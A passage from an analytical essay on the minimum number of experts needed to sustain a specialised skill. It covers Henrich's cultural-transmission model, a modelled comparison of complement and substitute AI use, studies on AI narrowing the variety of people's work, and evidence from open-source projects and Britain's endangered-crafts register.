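The specialty's 300 experts are enough if training is planned, because the minimum is then 180, the number needed for checking. Without planning, the specialty would need 1,500 experts to have enough people with the rarest sub-skill. Most fields let people choose their own specialties, so they are probably closer to the unplanned case. The cheapest way to protect the specialty may therefore be to find out which sub-skills fewer than 25 experts have and pay people to learn them.

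### How AI changes the number of learners

The discussion so far assumes that every successor becomes as good as the teacher. Henrich's formal model drops that assumption, and its critical population depends on the ratio of copying loss (α) to spread (β). A hard skill with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550 learners. This number counts the learners who try to copy the most skilled person, not the experts, so it doesn't belong in the table above. In *Effective population size and cultural evolution*, Premo (2016) confirmed with simulations that the effect of population size in Henrich's formal model comes from those learners.

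Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) add AI to this formal model in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. "Complement" users ask AI for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while "substitute" users have AI produce most of the result. Zhong and colleagues assume that both kinds of use bring the typical learner closer to the demonstrator (a lower α) and make learners' results more alike (a lower β). In their main comparison, complement use cuts α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, and substitute use cuts both by half.

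One simulation modeled populations of 1,000 people, a tenth of whom started out using AI, with 100 runs of each version. People could switch to the habits of someone more skilled. Populations whose AI users used AI as a substitute did better at first, but those whose users used it as a complement overtook them after 18 generations. Eighteen generations of engineers would span several centuries, but in songwriting, where people pick up new styles within a year or two, the same number of rounds of learning might take a few decades.

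Substitute use spreads anyway because it benefits each person who adopts it. In the simulation, α starts at 1 and β at 0.5, so learners without AI end up 0.71 below the demonstrator on average, complement users 0.53 below and substitute users 0.36 below. Anyone comparing themselves with colleagues would conclude that substitution works best. But the next generation copies the best person, and in a population of 1,000, the best complement user is about 3.3 above the average, while the best substitute user is only 1.7 above. Everyone shares the loss of an outstanding person to copy, so nobody takes it into account when choosing how to use AI. Similarly, engineers in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's formal model ignore their own small contributions to general knowledge.

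The simulated skill was easy. Its ratio of α to β was 2, which gives a critical population of about four. A population of 1,000 was therefore never in danger of losing the skill, and the simulation compares only rates of progress. Putting the same changes into Henrich's formula with a ratio of 9 shows what they would do to a hard skill.

| Effect of AI | New α/β | Critical population (N*) |
|---|---|---|
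| None | 9 | 4,550 |
| Cuts α by 20% and β by 5% | 7.6 | 1,100 |
| Cuts both by 50% | 9 | 4,550 |
| Cuts α by 20% and β by 40% | 12 | 91,000 |
| Cuts α by 20% and β by 50% | 14.4 | 1,000,000 |

Under the complement values from the main comparison, sustaining the skill with AI takes a quarter as many learners. Halving both the spread and learners' distance from the demonstrator leaves the critical population unchanged but halves the pace of change. That holds back a field that is improving, but it also slows decline, so a field of 1,000 learners would lose this skill half as fast. The last two rows use the values that Zhong and colleagues list for complement and substitute users in a separate experiment. Both sets of values are disastrous, so calling a use of AI "complementary" doesn't make it safe. Its safety depends on how much it narrows the spread for each step it brings learners closer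 to the demonstrator.

Zhong and colleagues turn this into a test. If a whole population adopts AI, skill grows more slowly than without it when

(percentage cut in β) ÷ (percentage cut in α) > α ÷ [β(0.577 + ln N)]

The right-hand side is 1 at the critical population and falls as the number of learners grows. For a skill with a ratio of 7 and 5,000 learners, it is 0.77, so an AI tool that cuts α by 20 per cent slows progress if it cuts β by more than about 15 per cent. For a skill with a ratio of 9 and 300 learners, the same cut in α raises the threshold for the cut in β to about 29 per cent. Narrowing therefore harms large fields more. One passage in the paper states that larger populations can tolerate more narrowing, but this conflicts with the formula and with the paper's own simulations of different population sizes.

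The separate experiment tested whether dividing people into groups could stop substitute use from spreading. Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three groups. Complement use eventually took over when 85 per cent of contacts stayed within a group, but substitute use took over when everyone mixed freely. In another set of runs, more than 90 per cent of contacts had to stay within groups for complement use to take over. Zhong and colleagues recommend keeping organisations distinct and training several specialised AI models instead of one general one. Training several models seems easier, because a profession that isolated itself this much would also lose the benefits of outside contact, as the Polar Inuit did.

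Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the formal model quantitatively. The model also leaves out AI that makes its own discoveries or shortens each round of learning.

Its most doubtful assumption for a field that needs experts is that AI reduces copying loss. This is plausible for work people do with AI, but less so for unaided work, as Shen and Tamkin's quiz suggests. If AI raised α by 10 per cent for unaided work and cut β by 5 per cent, the critical population for the hard skill would rise from 4,550 to about 19,000.

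### Does AI make people's work more alike?

If AI narrows the spread, the effect should be visible in what people produce. Most studies measure variety, meaning how much pieces of work differ from one another, whereas Henrich's β measures how much they differ in quality. The two may be correlated, since unusual methods are more likely to produce far better or far worse results, but very different projects could all be mediocre.

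AI reduces variety in brainstorming. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled earlier experiments and found that people who worked with AI produced less diverse sets of ideas than people who worked without it, by 0.86 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but it is based on only six measurements. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that ideas from AI models were more alike than ideas from people in all five datasets it compared. The models included GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old, and what people do with a model's ideas can be much more varied than the ideas themselves.

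Evidence from finished work is more encouraging. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where programmers compete to make the best predictions from data. Programs that use random numbers need an arbitrary starting value, and one sign of AI was the choice of 42, which was already popular because of a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. Its popularity grew about four times as fast after ChatGPT's release, and 92 per cent of the programs that set a starting value used it by May 2026.

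The wording of the programs also became more similar, especially in variable names and in the routine code for loading data and drawing charts. The machine-learning algorithms didn't become more similar, and neither did the overall approach, which Burtch measured with an AI model that represents what a piece of code is for. The most unusual programs were as unusual as before. Burtch suggests that only some parts of the code became uniform because people specify the method when they ask AI for code and leave the rest to it.

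This is reassuring about β, because skill in Henrich's model depends on a few exceptional learners. But Kaggle ranks contestants and shows them their scores, so they have a strong reason to try something different. Contests with more AI-written comments also had slightly less variety in approach by one of Burtch's two measures, which is a weak sign of convergence. Burtch expects methods to converge too if people start letting AI choose those as well.

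AI agents working alone don't always settle on one method either. Alizadeh and colleagues compared 20 runs each of Claude Code and Codex with 20 of the human teams. Codex's analyses were about as varied as the human ones, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many versions of the analysis as Codex. No AI analysis exactly matched a human one. Even so, both agents differed from people in the same direction on one outcome, a combined scale of support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect the agents built this scale from a more uniform set of survey questions, whereas the human teams followed different theories.

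The narrowing of topics across science as a whole has been slight so far. Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than other papers. The pattern held in more than 70 per cent of over two hundred sub-fields. Papers using AI clustered where data were plentiful, so a specialty with few data, such as one where test results take ten years, may attract less attention from researchers who use AI.

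In Go, AI seems to have increased both the variety and the quality of human players' moves. Memorisation doesn't fully explain this, because Shin and colleagues excluded every move that matched the AI program's first choice and still found that players' moves improved sharply.

None of these studies measured α or β. An employer could measure them by training some apprentices with AI and others without it, then testing everyone unaided. The average score would show whether AI had changed the copying loss, and the gap between the best apprentices and the average would show whether AI had narrowed the spread. Bell's study of weavers in Tonga shows that researchers can estimate α and β for a real craft.

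### How small are the communities that survive?

Some communities get by with far fewer people than these calculations suggest. In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) used the official 2008 scores of British university research groups. In most subjects, larger groups scored higher per person, but only up to a certain size. They attribute this to communication, since a newcomer to a small group can work with everyone in it, while a large group splits into smaller circles.

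They call half of that size the critical mass. When a group is above the critical mass, hiring one more person into it adds more to the subject's total output than hiring the same person into a large group. The critical mass was two or fewer in pure mathematics, six in applied mathematics, 13 in physics and 20 in medical sciences. They left out engineering because they could see no clear pattern.

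These numbers describe a good size for a group in one university, whose members also read papers and meet colleagues from elsewhere. Kenna and Berche call smaller groups vulnerable to extinction, but they didn't track whether any closed. Quality could also lead to size, because good groups attract money and staff, although Kenna and Berche argue that quality would then keep rising with size instead of levelling off. *Academic research groups* (2015), which defends the theory, notes that several analyses based on citations found no critical mass.

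Open-source software often depends on one person. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimated the "truck factor", the smallest number of developers whose departure would put a project in serious trouble, for 1,932 popular projects. The truck factor was one for 57 per cent of the projects and two for another 25 per cent. At some point, 16 per cent of the projects had lost all their core developers, and 41 per cent of those found a new core developer. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study with 36,464 projects, many of them less popular. About 90 per cent had lost their whole core team at least once, and only 27 per cent of those recovered. In both studies, the projects that recovered usually needed only one newcomer.

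The truck factor is a rough measure because it counts only the main authors of at least half of a project's files, and other people may understand those files too. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) asked developers whether losing the people it identified would cause trouble, and developers from only 39 per cent of the projects agreed. One pointed out that anyone could start contributing. A project that nobody revives may simply be finished or obsolete.

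A software project can survive with one developer because its code is a nearly complete record, a newcomer can run it to see whether a change works, and millions of programmers could take over. But such a project may still have too few people to check the work. Avelino and colleagues give the example of OpenSSL, encryption software that two-thirds of web servers relied on. A single developer maintained it until 2014, when people discovered Heartbleed, a flaw that affected millions of sites.

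Traditional crafts are a closer match for the pressure-vessel specialty because less of their knowledge is on record. *The Radcliffe Red List of Endangered Crafts* (Bertram, 2017), the first edition of Britain's register of endangered crafts, set no fixed minimum because the number of practitioners needed varies from craft to craft. As a rough guide, a craft with fewer than five practitioners was likely to be classed as critically endangered and one with more than a hundred as viable. The final classification also depended on practitioners' ages, training opportunities and demand. These figures reflect the compilers' judgement and were not derived from records of which crafts had died out.

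A craft can disappear when one person dies, and very few people may be enough to revive it. According to the Heritage Crafts Association's *The HCA Red List of Endangered Crafts* (2019), making moulds for handmade paper became extinct in Britain when its last practitioner, Ron MacDonald, died in 2017. The same edition removed sieve and riddle making from the list of extinct crafts. NSEAD's *Craft skills under threat with 37 additions to the Red List* reports that two new makers had revived it. Sieves are easy to test, and old ones survive as examples, so this revival doesn't show that two people could bring back every craft.

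Crafts with very few practitioners can last for years. IHBC's *Heritage Crafts Red List of Endangered Crafts 2025 published* (2025) reports that no craft had died out in Britain since 2023, when the register listed 62 as critically endangered. But two years is short compared with a working life. Even with no extinctions among 62 crafts in that time, each craft's risk of dying out could still be as high as about 2.4 per cent a year, and at that rate about half would be gone in 30 years.
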